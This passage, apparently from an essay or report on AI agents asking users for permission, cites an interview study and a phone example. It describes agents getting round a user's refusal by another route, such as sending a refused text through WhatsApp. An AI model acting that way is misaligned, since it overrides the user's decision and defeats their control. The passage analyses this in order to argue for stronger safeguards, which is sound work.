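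Asking also fails to protect the user if the assistant can get around a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. On a phone, a user could refuse to let the assistant send a text, and the assistant could then send the same words through WhatsApp. To prevent this, the phone would have to apply the refusal to that message in every app.
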